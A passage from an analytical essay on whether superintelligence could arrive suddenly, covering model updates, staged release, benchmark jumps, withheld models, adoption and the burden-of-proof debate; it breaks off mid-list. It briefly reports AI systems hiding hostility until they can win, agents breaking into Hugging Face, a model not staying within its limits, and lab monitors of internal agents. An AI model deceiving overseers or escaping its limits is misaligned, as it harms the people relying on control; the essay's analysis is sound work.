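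Like Hanson, Grace thinks people owe most of their power to what others have discovered and built. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average person today can order drinks from across the ocean. She adds that a person's power depends on the role and rights society gives them. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with someone as brilliant as John von Neumann working on it.

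This is a good argument against a single clever machine. It is weaker against a million of them, as Grace recognises, because a large enough group of AI systems could itself work on the scale of a society. The number of copies therefore matters to her argument too. A system with 1,250 workers would be the size of a research institute, while one with a million would have ten times as many workers as the Manhattan Project had, though it would still lack physical materials such as uranium.

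Legal authority is harder to multiply. A company can let its AI sign contracts and hire staff on its behalf, but it can't give the AI powers the company itself lacks, such as the power to take over a port or approve its own power station. Without legal rights, a system acting for itself would have to work through people at every step. Karnofsky thinks it would find people to do this, and it might need only a few, though any of them could go to the police.

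Grace thinks AI systems would also have a serious disadvantage as employees, because people couldn't fully trust them. If people can't tell what an AI's values are, they have a reason to prefer a human with good tools who would do the job equally well. The size of this disadvantage depends on how much better the AI is. *Takeover Not Required*, an essay from MIRI (where Yudkowsky and Soares work) that gives only its author's view, imagines two investment firms with equally good AI traders. The first has a team that checks every recommendation before acting on it, and the second does whatever its AI suggests. If the AIs are better than human traders, the second firm makes far more money because it can trade far more often.

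The example assumes that the AI has already proved itself, which normally takes time. A superintelligence would have no record of its own on its first day, but it might not need one if people treated it as the next version of something they already trusted.

### When the new system is an update

The MIRI essay makes this its main argument. People connect the best AI they can afford to anything it can improve, and they switch when a better one comes out. Switching is also getting easier, because AI can do much of the work of moving old data and software to a new system. The essay concludes that the first system strong enough to threaten humanity will probably already be running large parts of the economy and wouldn't have to break in, because people would have connected it themselves.

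Suppose a hospital has spent three years deciding what its AI assistant may do unsupervised. The assistant can now read patients' records, order supplies and reschedule surgeries. Its model runs through the developer's service rather than on the hospital's own computers. One night the developer replaces that model with a much stronger one. By morning the new model has all the old one's permissions, and nobody at the hospital has tested it.

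This complicates the case for a gradual transition. Narayanan and Kapoor may be right that hospitals take decades to adopt AI, but a hospital doesn't have to start again with each new model. While society adjusts to the early systems, AI also gains connections, permissions and a reputation for reliability. Slow adoption of those systems could therefore make it possible to adopt a later one overnight.

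This is also a problem for the view that superintelligence could arrive suddenly, because the resources would be in place only after years of the gradual change that a sudden arrival is supposed to skip. By then the hospital would have had some experience of AI mistakes and probably some rules for dealing with them. The new model would also inherit only what people had given the old one. Permission to reschedule an operation doesn't include permission to build a factory, so the model would have to get any further powers some other way.

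The shortage of chips would also slow many updates. If the stronger model needs ten times as much computing for each token, the same machines can handle only a tenth of the work. The developer would have to ration access or charge much more, and most users would stay on the old model for a while. A new model could replace the old one everywhere overnight only if it were much better and cost about the same to run.

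Updates also make failures happen together. A fault in a new model could, on the same day, reach every hospital, bank and ministry that used it, whereas a fault in one human employee usually stays with that employee. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo said that if a handful of companies each ran a million copies of a few AI models, about ten minds would get to decide almost everything.

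The obvious safeguard is staged release, in which the developer gives the new model to a few users first, watches what it does, and widens access only if nothing goes badly wrong. OpenAI did something like this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model, releasing four versions of increasing size over about nine months. Customers can also stay on the old version until they have tested the new one, and if the new model is much stronger, they can withhold the old one's permissions until it has shown it can be trusted with them. The old model should stay available so that customers can go back to it.

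The MIRI essay is pessimistic about going back once AI is in use. If AI helps a hospital save two hundred patients a week instead of one hundred, removing it means letting a hundred more people die each week. This is a strong argument against switching off all AI, but a weaker one against returning to last month's model, which might save 190.

More seriously, staged release catches only the faults that appear early. Karnofsky expects hostile systems to behave well until there are enough of them to win, much as people planning a revolution avoid hopeless attacks on the government. A trial with a few cautious customers would not reveal their hostility.

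Staged release also doesn't cover what happens inside the developer, whose own agents can start using a new model before any customer has it. Anthropic says an automated monitor checks everything its internal agents do before they do it. In August 2026 it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a second system looks for problems that develop more slowly and flags about 100,000 records of agents' work a week for further automated review. People see about fifty of the most urgent cases a week. That is few enough to examine properly, but they have to rely on the automated systems to pick the right ones. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it also plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations, with access like that of its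 own risk teams.

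## Whether society would see it coming and adjust in time

Anthropic's reviewers can examine what the company's unreleased models do, but almost everyone else has to judge AI by published test scores and the products they can buy. This evidence would give useful warning of a superintelligence only if the scores rose fairly smoothly and covered laboratories' unreleased systems too. People would also need enough time to act on the warning.

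### One new model, measured two ways

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI built from nearly 40 separate tests, has risen steadily. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, scored 167, a gain of about 16 points a year. Epoch AI had already found that the best score was rising by 14 points a year, and its trend line gave 165.3 for the day of Astra's release, with a 90 per cent range of 162 to 171. By this measure, Astra was almost exactly what people should have expected.

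Astra's result on another test, ARC-AGI-3, was a shock. The test puts an AI system into unfamiliar games without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all of the games. When the test came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5 per cent. Less than six months later, Astra scored 62.7 per cent, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test. ARC Prize called this a "step-function change", though it doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

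Many news reports gave a more dramatic comparison, 99.9 per cent for Astra against 7.8 per cent for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that this is misleading because the two models were tested with different harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test. Sol's standard harness carries forward only the notes a model chooses to keep, while Astra's also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. With that harness, Astra scored 96.7 per cent even at the lowest reasoning setting. Anyone who had tested Astra only with the standard harness would have badly underestimated what it could do. A change in the surrounding software can evidently produce a large jump without a new model.

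Sol and Astra came out eight weeks apart. The table compares them on several tests, using the standard harness for ARC-AGI-3. The security scores come from programmer Simon Willison's blog summary of the launch, and the computer-use scores come from OpenAI.

| Test | What it covers | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | many tests combined | 161 | 167 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | learning unfamiliar games | 7.8% | 62.7% |
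| ExploitBench | computer security | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitGym | computer security | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | using a computer | 65.7% | 72.6% |

An index that combines dozens of tests will smooth out a leap on any one of them. A steady line on such an index is therefore good evidence about AI in general but poor evidence about any single ability, including those that would matter most if superintelligence arrived suddenly. Artificial Analysis (2026), which publishes its own index, found Astra level with a rival, Claude Fable 5.1, while OpenAI described Astra as "a significant jump in cyber capabilities".

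The index also has no natural scale. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the distances between models are meaningful, according to Globaia, a site that charts the data. Nobody knows how many points separate Astra from a superintelligence.

Steady progress can also change speed. Before the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the best score was rising by only about 6 points a year. Epoch AI had earlier dated the change to April 2024 and estimated the rates at about 8 points a year before it and 15 after. Extending the older, slower trend to September 2026 would have predicted a score of about 145. The best models had passed that score by April 2025, about seventeen months sooner, without any enormous leap.

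### Ten steps in a row

Suppose a task takes ten steps and one mistake ruins it. A system that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time completes the whole task about 11 per cent of the time, because 0.8 to the tenth power is about 0.11. At 90 per cent a step it succeeds about 35 per cent of the time, and at 99 per cent about 90 per cent of the time. Gains of ten points and then nine in accuracy on each step take the system from nearly useless to fairly dependable.

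This assumes that the system can't correct its mistakes and that one mistake doesn't make another more likely. Real tasks don't fit these assumptions exactly, but the effect is common. People who look only at finished work see a sudden change that they could have anticipated by measuring performance on each step.

ARC-AGI-3 may be an example of this. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to waste moves even in games they solved. It found instead that leading models generally play about as efficiently as a person once they have inferred how a game works. With the more generous harness, Astra used fewer moves than the typical human player on 96 per cent of levels.

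Progress may have been steadier than it looks from the scores. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent in July, between the March and September results. When each score is converted to odds, or points won for each point missed, the odds rose about threefold a month both from March to July and from July to September. Three results are too few to establish a trend, and this one is easy to see only in hindsight. In March, when every model scored near zero, nobody could have told from the scores whether success was six months or six years away.

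Researchers have argued about such jumps since 2022, when Jason Wei and colleagues published *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. Wei's team called an ability emergent if small models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small models' results. For example, the smaller versions of GPT-3 could hardly add three-digit numbers, but the version with 13 billion parameters did much better.

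Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in a 2023 reply, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that the scoring had produced most of the jumps. If a sum counts as correct only when every digit is right, a model that gets steadily better at individual digits will score near zero for a long time, and then its score will rise quickly. When they gave partial credit, the progress looked smooth. In one large collection of tests, more than nine in ten of the supposed emergent abilities had appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores. By choosing a harsh enough score, they also made ordinary image-recognition networks appear to gain emergent abilities.

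Later work partly supports each side. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by their size. On some tasks, models did no better than chance until their predictions reached a certain quality, even when graded with partial credit, so some thresholds seem to be real. That year Charlie Snell and colleagues found a way to anticipate some of them. When they gave small models extra training on a task, the improvement appeared at a smaller scale, which let them predict results for models trained with up to four times as much computing power. If training runs grow as fast as OpenAI's computing power has, the method gives roughly a year's notice, and only for abilities somebody has thought to test.

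Schaeffer and colleagues' argument is useful to forecasters, who can look for a smoother measure. It is less useful to everyone else, because many outcomes people care about are all-or-nothing. A break-in that fails at the ninth of ten steps is still a failed break-in. Society could therefore experience the change as abrupt, even if specialists had watched the accuracy of each step rise for years.

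### Jumps in the history of technology

AI Impacts (2019) tried to find out how often technologies had jumped in the past, starting with around ninety suggested cases of abrupt change. For the cases it pursued, it found something measurable, such as how much cotton a person could clean in a day, and extended the earlier trend. It then measured how many years ahead of that trend each jump was. For example, if a quantity had been rising by two units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, it made a hundred years' progress in five, which is a jump of 95 years.

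AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) covers 38 trends. Twenty of them had at least one jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and 15 had one of more than a hundred years. In 12, the earlier trend was clear enough for a jump of a century or more to stand out. The researchers picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so these shares are best read as a rough upper limit. Neither of the two AI trends, chess program ratings from 1984 to 2018 and image recognition error rates around the 2012 neural network AlexNet, had a jump of ten years.

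Nuclear weapons produced one of the largest sudden jumps in technological progress. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that explosives took about a thousand years to go from half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times its power. But a large jump doesn't always change the world. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship built in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. There were never enough passengers or cargo to fill it, and it lost money for years before its owners sold it to lay telegraph cable.

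The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic is more instructive for AI. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane flew as fast as the best ocean liners of 1909, but only for a few hundred feet. Aeroplanes got faster over the next sixteen years without affecting the record for crossing the ocean, because none could fly that far. In 1919 one crossed at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Somebody who studied only crossing times would have had no warning of this jump, but the speed and range of earlier aeroplanes could have been used to predict it fairly well.

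That is encouraging if people know which underlying trends to follow. For AI, the candidates include accuracy per step, the length of task a system can complete, and how much AI speeds up research. But the most important change that led to nuclear weapons was a discovery in basic physics, which no earlier trend in explosives would have revealed.

AI Impacts' thresholds are also too coarse to show whether society would have time to react to AI. In September 2024, o1-mini, the first reasoning model on Epoch AI's index, scored 6.6 points above the previous best. At the old rate, that gain would have taken about thirteen months, but it took three, so by AI Impacts' method it was a ten-month jump. That is far too small for AI Impacts' list, yet it is longer than *AI 2027* allows between its first superhuman programmer and its superintelligence.

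AI Futures Project, the group behind that scenario, doesn't think its argument needs a sudden jump. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, agrees that AI's role in AI research will grow gradually and says the group's own model has no discontinuities. It compares the curve to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is only slightly higher than the next but the slope is still too steep for anyone to want to ski down.

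### Models the public hasn't seen

Epoch AI's steady line consists mostly of models that customers can use. Several of the most capable models of 2026 were unavailable to the public, at least for some time, so it is worth estimating how far behind the public was.

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of what it could do. METR tested an early version in March 2026 and added the result to its public chart on 8 May, five to ten weeks later. The result was only a lower limit of 16 hours on the length of task the model could complete half the time, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

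Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's knowledge cutoff as April 2026, so OpenAI can't have finished it before then. According to Reuters, OpenAI said on 7 August that it couldn't rule out that the unreleased model had reached the company's "critical" level of cyber capability. On 3 September OpenAI opened the model to a limited set of organisations, with paying users to follow "over the coming days". The public therefore heard about the model's abilities at most about four months after OpenAI had it close to its final form, and a little under four weeks before the release began.

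The public learned about trouble with GPT-6.1 Astra from a newspaper. On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved a release planned for October, because in internal tests the model didn't reliably stay within the limits OpenAI had set. Outsiders can't calculate the delay without knowing when OpenAI first ran the model, though the planned date suggests weeks or a few months. (OpenAI has since launched GPT-6.2 Astra.)

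In September OpenAI claimed that its mathematics model had produced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. On 6 October it published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by the same model. The Next Web pointed out that OpenAI hadn't released the model. Mathematicians could check the proofs, but nobody outside OpenAI could find out what else the model could do.

The delay seems to have been somewhere between a few weeks and about four months. At 14 points a year, Epoch AI's index rises nearly five points in four months, which is about the difference between Claude Fable 5, the best model of June, and Astra. Outsiders were therefore roughly one generation behind. That is uncomfortable but probably manageable at the present pace. But Agent-4, the system in *AI 2027*, makes a year's progress every week, and at that pace a four-month delay would leave the public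 about seventeen years behind.

The estimate is also biased, because it can include only models that outsiders have heard of. Sarma and colleagues want laboratories to track, in a standard format, the share of their research that AI is automating, because outsiders' estimates from indirect signs would be far less reliable. They expect companies to hesitate for competitive reasons, so an industry agreement or help from governments may be necessary.

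Withholding a dangerous model can be responsible, and OpenAI was surely right not to sell a system that exceeded its limits. But withholding means the public is likely to know least about the models that would worry it most. Companies can reduce this problem by letting independent evaluators use a withheld model, as METR used Mythos Preview, provided the evaluators may publish their findings before the next model replaces it.

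### A plan to release nothing until the end

Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever helped to start after leaving OpenAI in 2024, announced that its first product would be a safe superintelligence and that it would do nothing else until then. The founders thought this would protect their researchers from the distraction of selling products and from short-term commercial pressure. If they had succeeded exactly as planned, their customers would have gone from having none of the company's products to having a superintelligence.

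In November 2025 Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he was reconsidering his original plan, partly because superintelligence might take a long time to build and partly because he had come to think it more important for people to encounter powerful AI early and in stages. People find it hard to imagine a system that doesn't exist yet, he said, and reading an essay about one affects them less than seeing it work. He expected governments and rival companies to take safety more seriously once they had seen powerful AI work. He added that even under the original plan he would have released the finished system gradually.

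Nothing about the technology forced Sutskever to adopt his first plan or to change it, and he could change his mind again. How suddenly a superintelligence reaches the public therefore depends partly on what its owners decide, and no measurement of technical progress can settle that in advance. Forecasts based on what companies usually do have some value, because most companies need to release products to earn revenue. But a company with patient investors can wait, and a company has a reason to wait if its AI is worth more for its own research than as a product.

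His choice applies only to a system that does what its owner wants. If a system escaped, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face, it could affect outsiders before anyone decided to release it.

### Fast users and slow firms

Estimates of how quickly people adopt a model once it is on sale depend on whom researchers count. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share of American firms using AI had risen from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, based on the same Census Bureau question. At that rate, AI would take nearly five more years to reach half of all firms. By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT's weekly users doubled from 400 million to 800 million in the eight months to October 2025.

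Both figures can mislead. A count of firms usually gives a village bakery the same weight as a national bank, and it can miss employees who use AI without telling their managers. A count of weekly users includes people who asked for one recipe. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but this use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

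The AI Futures Project thinks hours are the wrong thing to count. People spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon, it points out, and that was enough to change how they shop. An official could get a tariff policy from a chatbot in a single session. (Some journalists suspected that this had happened in 2025, because popular chatbots recommended much the same formula that the Trump administration had used. The administration denied it.)

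Its main objection is that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, such as hospitals and courts, when the boldest will determine how quickly AI is adopted. In its view, doctors bypassed their hospitals. A hospital that wants a tool to predict sepsis has to hold meetings, sign a contract and train its staff, but a doctor who wants a second opinion on a treatment plan can ask ChatGPT. In one study, 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Another found that the share of legal professionals using AI had risen from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. In a survey of government employees, 51 per cent said they used AI at least several times a week.

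These figures were already dated when the reply appeared in 2025, and they show how many people use AI but little about what it changed. They are still hard to reconcile with a prediction of decades of delay. The reply also mentions a major social media site's built-in chatbot, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an update that nobody seemed to have tested. Its owner briefly took it down, then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it for facts. That episode doesn't fit very well with a theory in which safety worries slow everything down.

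The AI Futures Project adds that its scenario needs only a few organisations to adopt AI quickly, chiefly the laboratories, the government and the armed forces. Laboratories face little regulation of how they use their own models, and their staff are better at using AI than anybody. The project also responds to Narayanan and Kapoor's example of self-driving cars. Like LeCun, it compares the cars with teenagers, who learn to drive quickly, but it concludes that the cars may have been delayed because current AI learns inefficiently. If AI learned as quickly as a teenager, much of that delay would disappear.

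The boldest users can set the speed only where they don't need others to take part. The rebuttal is therefore strong for AI research and cyberattacks, which a sudden arrival requires. It is weaker for the claim that AI will soon transform the whole economy, because in work such as drug development the slowest participant sets the speed.

### Using AI is not the same as adjusting to it

If three-quarters of the doctors in a hospital consult a chatbot that the hospital never approved, the hospital has adopted AI quickly but hardly adjusted to it. It may have no record of which decisions the chatbot influenced and no rule about who is responsible when the advice is wrong. Next month's model could give worse advice about children's doses, and the hospital would have no way of noticing.

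The AI Futures Project's evidence that AI has bypassed institutions is thus also evidence that the institutions are behind. This is a problem too for the gradualists, who expect society to become better prepared as it gains experience, because experience helps an institution only if somebody collects it. A thousand doctors may each catch one bad AI suggestion and learn to be careful without their hospital learning anything. Lawyers have adapted a little more visibly, since those who cite cases that a chatbot invented tend to get caught in open court, where other lawyers and judges hear about it.

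To measure whether society is keeping up, we could compare how long institutions take to respond with how fast AI changes. Adoption figures can't show this, because they rise either way. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Astra in September 2026, a new model took the top score on Epoch AI's index at least eight times, or about once every seven weeks. At that rate, if hospitals took eighteen months to respond to a newly discovered fault, they would be making rules for a model that had since been surpassed about eleven times. Some of those rules would still work, such as one requiring a doctor to check every dose, but others would address faults that no longer exist and miss the new ones.

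Researchers could collect such evidence now by following a sample of known AI failures and recording how many months passed before the affected organisations changed what they did, and whether the same failure happened again elsewhere. If response times were falling, and repeated failures were becoming rarer even as people gave AI more to do, the gradualists would have good evidence that society was adjusting. If the same failures kept returning after each new model, high adoption would be a reason for worry.

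Hospitals, banks and ministries could also run drills. A bank might switch to an older AI model, or to no AI at all, without warning most of its staff, and see how long it took to restore normal service. If an organisation managed this easily in 2025 but couldn't in 2027, its dependence on AI would have grown faster than its ability to manage that dependence, even if its written plans looked adequate.

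Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments decide in advance what would make them reconsider their plans. They suggest two possible triggers: AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks by itself, and AI that has substantially automated more than half of AI research. They also say that annual assessments would be too slow if AI becomes transformative in the late 2020s. The share of Anthropic's research that Claude "leads" is a slightly different measure from the second trigger, but it rose from almost nothing to about half of that level in six months. A government that intended to act at 50 per cent would need its staff, legal powers and access to the laboratories ready well before the figure got there.

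## Who has to explain the mechanism

Preparing that far ahead takes money and political effort, so governments will want to know how the event would come about. Dean Ball asked for such an explanation in the November 2025 debate that Shapira hosted. He agreed with Max Tegmark that governments sometimes have to deal with rare disasters before they happen, and he thought AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons were foreseeable enough to plan for. But he said he hadn't seen equally persuasive evidence for human extinction "in terms of mechanically how would that work".

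Ball guesses that by about 2030 there will be AI that has largely solved mathematics, speeds up AI research, and writes code and reasons about law better than any person, so he wasn't asking how anyone would build a superintelligence. He put the chance that such a system would take over the world and kill large numbers of people at around 0.01 per cent. Tegmark put the chance of people losing control at over 90 per cent if companies remain free to release a superintelligence without showing that it is safe. The figures differ by a factor of about 9,000, though the two outcomes aren't quite the same.

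Yet the two men agree about the physics. Ball said the laws of physics don't rule out AI systems that could seriously endanger people, and Tegmark said they don't stop computers from becoming far better than people at every task. Tegmark also offered a rough mechanism, in which robots better than people at research, mining and building robot factories could make more robots and would no longer need anybody.

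Tegmark then said that people can build machines that don't need people, unless human brains contain some secret ingredient that machines can't have. On this view, sceptics are instead the ones who have to explain what would stop AI short of superintelligence, or what would keep each step slow enough for everyone else to follow.

Ball answered that people picture AI as a shock from outside, "like a meteor", hitting a society that does nothing in response. He thinks society adapts. He said that someone who had seen today's AI tools five years earlier would have expected them to ruin elections and put all software engineers out of work. This is a fair point about past predictions, but "society adapts" is no more detailed than "the robots build more robots", because it leaves out how quickly society adapts and to what.

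### Three ways to ask how

People who demand a mechanism can want very different amounts of detail. Suppose an engineer warns a town council that the river might flood. The council could ask her for a path the water could take to the town, which she could show on a map. It could ask for a causal model that calculates river height from rainfall, using measurable quantities, but a good one takes years of records. Or it could ask for the whole story, including which street floods first. Nobody could supply that, and the council would be foolish to ignore her warning because she couldn't.

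If the engineer says only that a flood is possible, the path is enough. If she says one is likely this winter, she needs either the model or a record of floods in similar winters. If she says it will be sudden, she also needs to know how fast the water rises and how long the town takes to evacuate, because three hours' warning is plenty for a village but very little for a city with one bridge.

To show that superintelligence is possible, somebody has to describe a route to it that doesn't conflict with anything we know. To show that it is likely, they need measurements, such as how much improvements in AI speed up research. Showing that it will arrive suddenly is the most demanding, because they have to establish how fast each step would happen and how fast rivals and institutions would respond.

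None of these claims requires a complete story, but writing one is a useful check because it may reveal steps that can't both happen. For example, the story might require a system to stay hidden from its owner while spending the owner's money.

Sceptics, too, have more to explain when they make stronger claims. A sceptic who says that progress might stay gradual only has to name a plausible obstacle, such as a shortage of chips, but one who says that it will stay gradual has to show that the obstacle is large enough to keep it so. Someone who isn't convinced by either side has made no forecast and doesn't have to explain a mechanism, but they can't plan as if they knew that nothing would happen.

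### Unless something prevents it

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers gave the best-known argument for putting the burden on sceptics. The argument has three steps.

1. Before long, there will be AI as intelligent as humans.
2. Soon after that, there will be AI more intelligent than any human.
3. Soon after that, there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

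Chalmers attached the condition "absent defeaters" to every step. A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. His examples include disasters, a lack of interest and deliberate prevention. If nobody can point to a defeater, the conclusion follows.

The argument depends most on its third step, which relies on Good's idea that machines could design better machines. For this to lead far beyond human intelligence, each gain in intelligence has to bring at least a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers thought this plausible because small differences between people seem to produce large differences in what they design. Alan Turing, for example, helped to invent the computer, though his brain was not so different from anyone else's.

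David Thorstad, another philosopher, replied in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that growth that keeps accelerating until machines far surpass people would be extraordinary, so anyone who predicts it needs very good evidence. He gave several reasons to expect growth to slow. Good ideas get harder to find, the slowest part of a process holds up the rest, and computing eventually runs into physical limits. The example of Turing covers only a small range of intelligence, and a pattern that holds there may fail well before superintelligence.

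Thorstad is right that "unless something prevents it" hides the difficult part. A war that destroyed every chip factory would be a defeater in the ordinary sense, an outside event that interrupts the process. Diminishing returns are part of the process, and they can make progress fade even if nothing goes wrong. So anyone who assumes high returns until proven otherwise has assumed most of the conclusion.

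But Thorstad's demand is strongest against growth that accelerates for a very long time, and superintelligence may not need that much. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) agree with him that such sustained growth is a strong assumption. They expect it to level off eventually, as growth in finite systems usually does, but add that nobody knows where. An S-shaped curve could flatten after AI software becomes ten times more efficient, or after it becomes ten million times more efficient.

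A sceptic who expects progress to stop near the human level also makes a specific claim. Human brains have to fit through a birth canal and run on about twenty watts, and neither limit applies to a data centre. Some other limit may stop AI at the same level, but that would be quite a coincidence, so the sceptic should be able to say what the limit is.

Chalmers's argument also gives very little support to a sudden arrival. He interpreted "before long" as within centuries and "soon after" as within decades, so someone could accept the whole argument and still expect society to have forty years to adjust between human-level AI and superintelligence.

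### Predicting the winner without the moves

Yudkowsky has often used chess to explain why he doesn't describe exactly how a superintelligence would win. A weak player playing the best chess program can't predict its moves, since anyone who could would play as well as the program. But the player can be very confident that the program will win. In the same way, he argues, people can expect to lose a conflict with a superintelligence without knowing how.

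This is a good answer to anyone who insists on the whole story. It works in chess, though, because there is a record to replace the story. Chess programs have played huge numbers of games, and the standard rating formula turns those results into predictions. If a program's rating is *D* points above its opponent's, its expected score per game is:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

Under the Elo formula, a program rated 400 points above its opponent should score about 0.91 points a game, and one rated 800 points above should score about 0.99. We can predict this without knowing any of the program's moves in advance. But no superintelligence has competed against a human society, so there are no results from which to calculate ratings.

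AI systems now beat people at many bounded tasks, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. These smaller contests make Yudkowsky's prediction more plausible than it was when he first made it, but they aren't enough to estimate the odds in a conflict where people control the power supply.

Chess also gives both players the same pieces. Even the best program will lose to a decent club player if it starts with a king and two pawns against a full set. To predict the winner, we need to know the starting position as well as the difference in skill. For a superintelligence, the starting position is the chips, money and access it has on its first day. The analogy also assumes that the program already exists, so it can't show that anybody will build a superintelligence, or how quickly.

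### Cowen asks for a model

In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen asked people who worry about AI causing extinction to publish a formal model, which is a more reasonable demand than asking for a list of moves. He pointed out that researchers who worry about climate change or epidemics have many models, and that anyone can inspect the assumptions and compare the results with data. He couldn't find such a model for AI extinction risk, despite some twenty years of serious discussion about AI.

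Earlier that spring, Scott Alexander had criticised a related essay in which Cowen argued that nobody could foresee what AI would do and that people should go ahead with it anyway. Alexander called this the "safe uncertainty fallacy", which is concluding that everything will be fine because the situation is completely uncertain. If astronomers saw an alien spaceship approaching Earth, he argued, nobody could calculate what the aliens would do, but it would be strange to find that reassuring.

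Alexander is right that the lack of a model doesn't show that something is safe, though it doesn't show that it's dangerous either. Complete ignorance would justify neither Tegmark's 90 per cent nor Ball's 0.01 per cent. Cowen's request is still useful because a published model lets other people find the assumption that produces the answer. For instance, when Cunningham and colleagues published their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration, readers could see how much depended on the returns to research.

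Researchers have since met part of Cowen's demand. They now have several models of how quickly AI might improve, but much less on what would follow. In the Shapira debate, Tegmark mentioned one attempt, a study he did with three graduate students at MIT of a popular plan for controlling superintelligence. In this plan, people supervise a system slightly more capable than themselves, that system supervises a stronger one, and so on. He said that control failed 92 per cent of the time even in their most optimistic scenario.

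That is a causal model, and people can argue about its inputs. But it covers only one plan for keeping control, so it doesn't give the chance that every plan fails. Tegmark seems to accept this, since he invited anyone with a better idea to publish it for others to examine.

### Four routes to superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues offer the kind of explanation sceptics ask for of how superintelligence would come about. They count a system as superintelligent only if it is more capable than large organisations of people, and they describe four ways AGI could lead to such a system.

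| Route | How it would work | What nobody knows |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | developers use more computing power, bigger models and more data | how much ability the extra scale buys |
| New methods | researchers replace today's way of building AI | which methods, and when |
| Collectives | many AGI systems work together like a firm or a market | whether groups of similar systems gain much from working together |
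| Recursive improvement | AI speeds up the research that improves AI | whether the gains explode or soon fade |

The weakest demand is for any path to superintelligence at all, and the table meets it. Of the routes in it, scaling is the most convincing. Genewein and colleagues ask readers to imagine millions or billions of human-level systems, each running at many times human speed. They think it would be hard to deny that these systems together were superintelligent, even if no single one was cleverer than a person. The main doubt is whether anyone could keep scaling up for long enough, because each further step needs more money, energy and chips.

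Scaling is also the only route with enough history for anyone to fit a forecast to it. Over the past decade, hardware improvements have given developers about 1.5 times as much computing power per dollar each year. Spending on hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year, and better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given result by about a factor of three. Together, these trends multiply "effective compute", the computing power available after allowing for better software:

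1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

Genewein and colleagues round this down to ten. If the trends lasted another decade, effective compute would grow ten billion times.

That is only half of the causal model that a claim of "likely" needs, because it leaves out how ability depends on effective compute. If each further step in ability takes ten times as much effective compute as the last, AI advances steadily, by one step a year. If ability rises in proportion to effective compute, AI becomes ten times as able every year, though it is unclear what that would mean in practice. Genewein and colleagues say nobody can settle which is closer to the truth, although recent test results suggest that progress has been speeding up.

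The factors that sceptics expect to slow AI progress are similarly uncertain. Genewein and colleagues discuss several, such as the supply of good human-written text, which developers may exhaust later this decade. But a sufficiently capable system might produce its own training data through simulations and experiments, so they treat how much each factor would slow progress as an open question. A sceptic who says that AI will run out of text hasn't yet shown that the shortage would slow it down.

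Having several routes raises the chance that at least one works. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four has a 30 per cent chance and that they are independent. The chance that all four fail is 0.7 to the fourth power, or 24 per cent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 76 per cent. But the routes aren't independent. A long chip shortage would hurt scaling, collectives and recursive improvement, making them more likely to fail together. Progress on one route can also help the others, so 76 per cent could be too low or too high.

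The four routes give the least support to the claim that superintelligence will arrive suddenly. Only recursive improvement might be fast enough, and Genewein and colleagues say there is no precedent on which to base a forecast of it. They suggest that a series of large changes across science and technology may be a more accurate picture than a single great change. Some of those changes wouldn't need better AI. If the cost of running today's systems fell fourfold a year, computing that now costs $1 billion would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

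### Six conditions for a fast catastrophe

Genewein and colleagues describe how superintelligence might come about, whereas Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, starts by assuming that it already exists. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) lists six conditions for a fast catastrophe, meaning one that takes minutes to a couple of weeks.

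1. A superintelligent system exists.
2. It already knows enough to cause a catastrophe.
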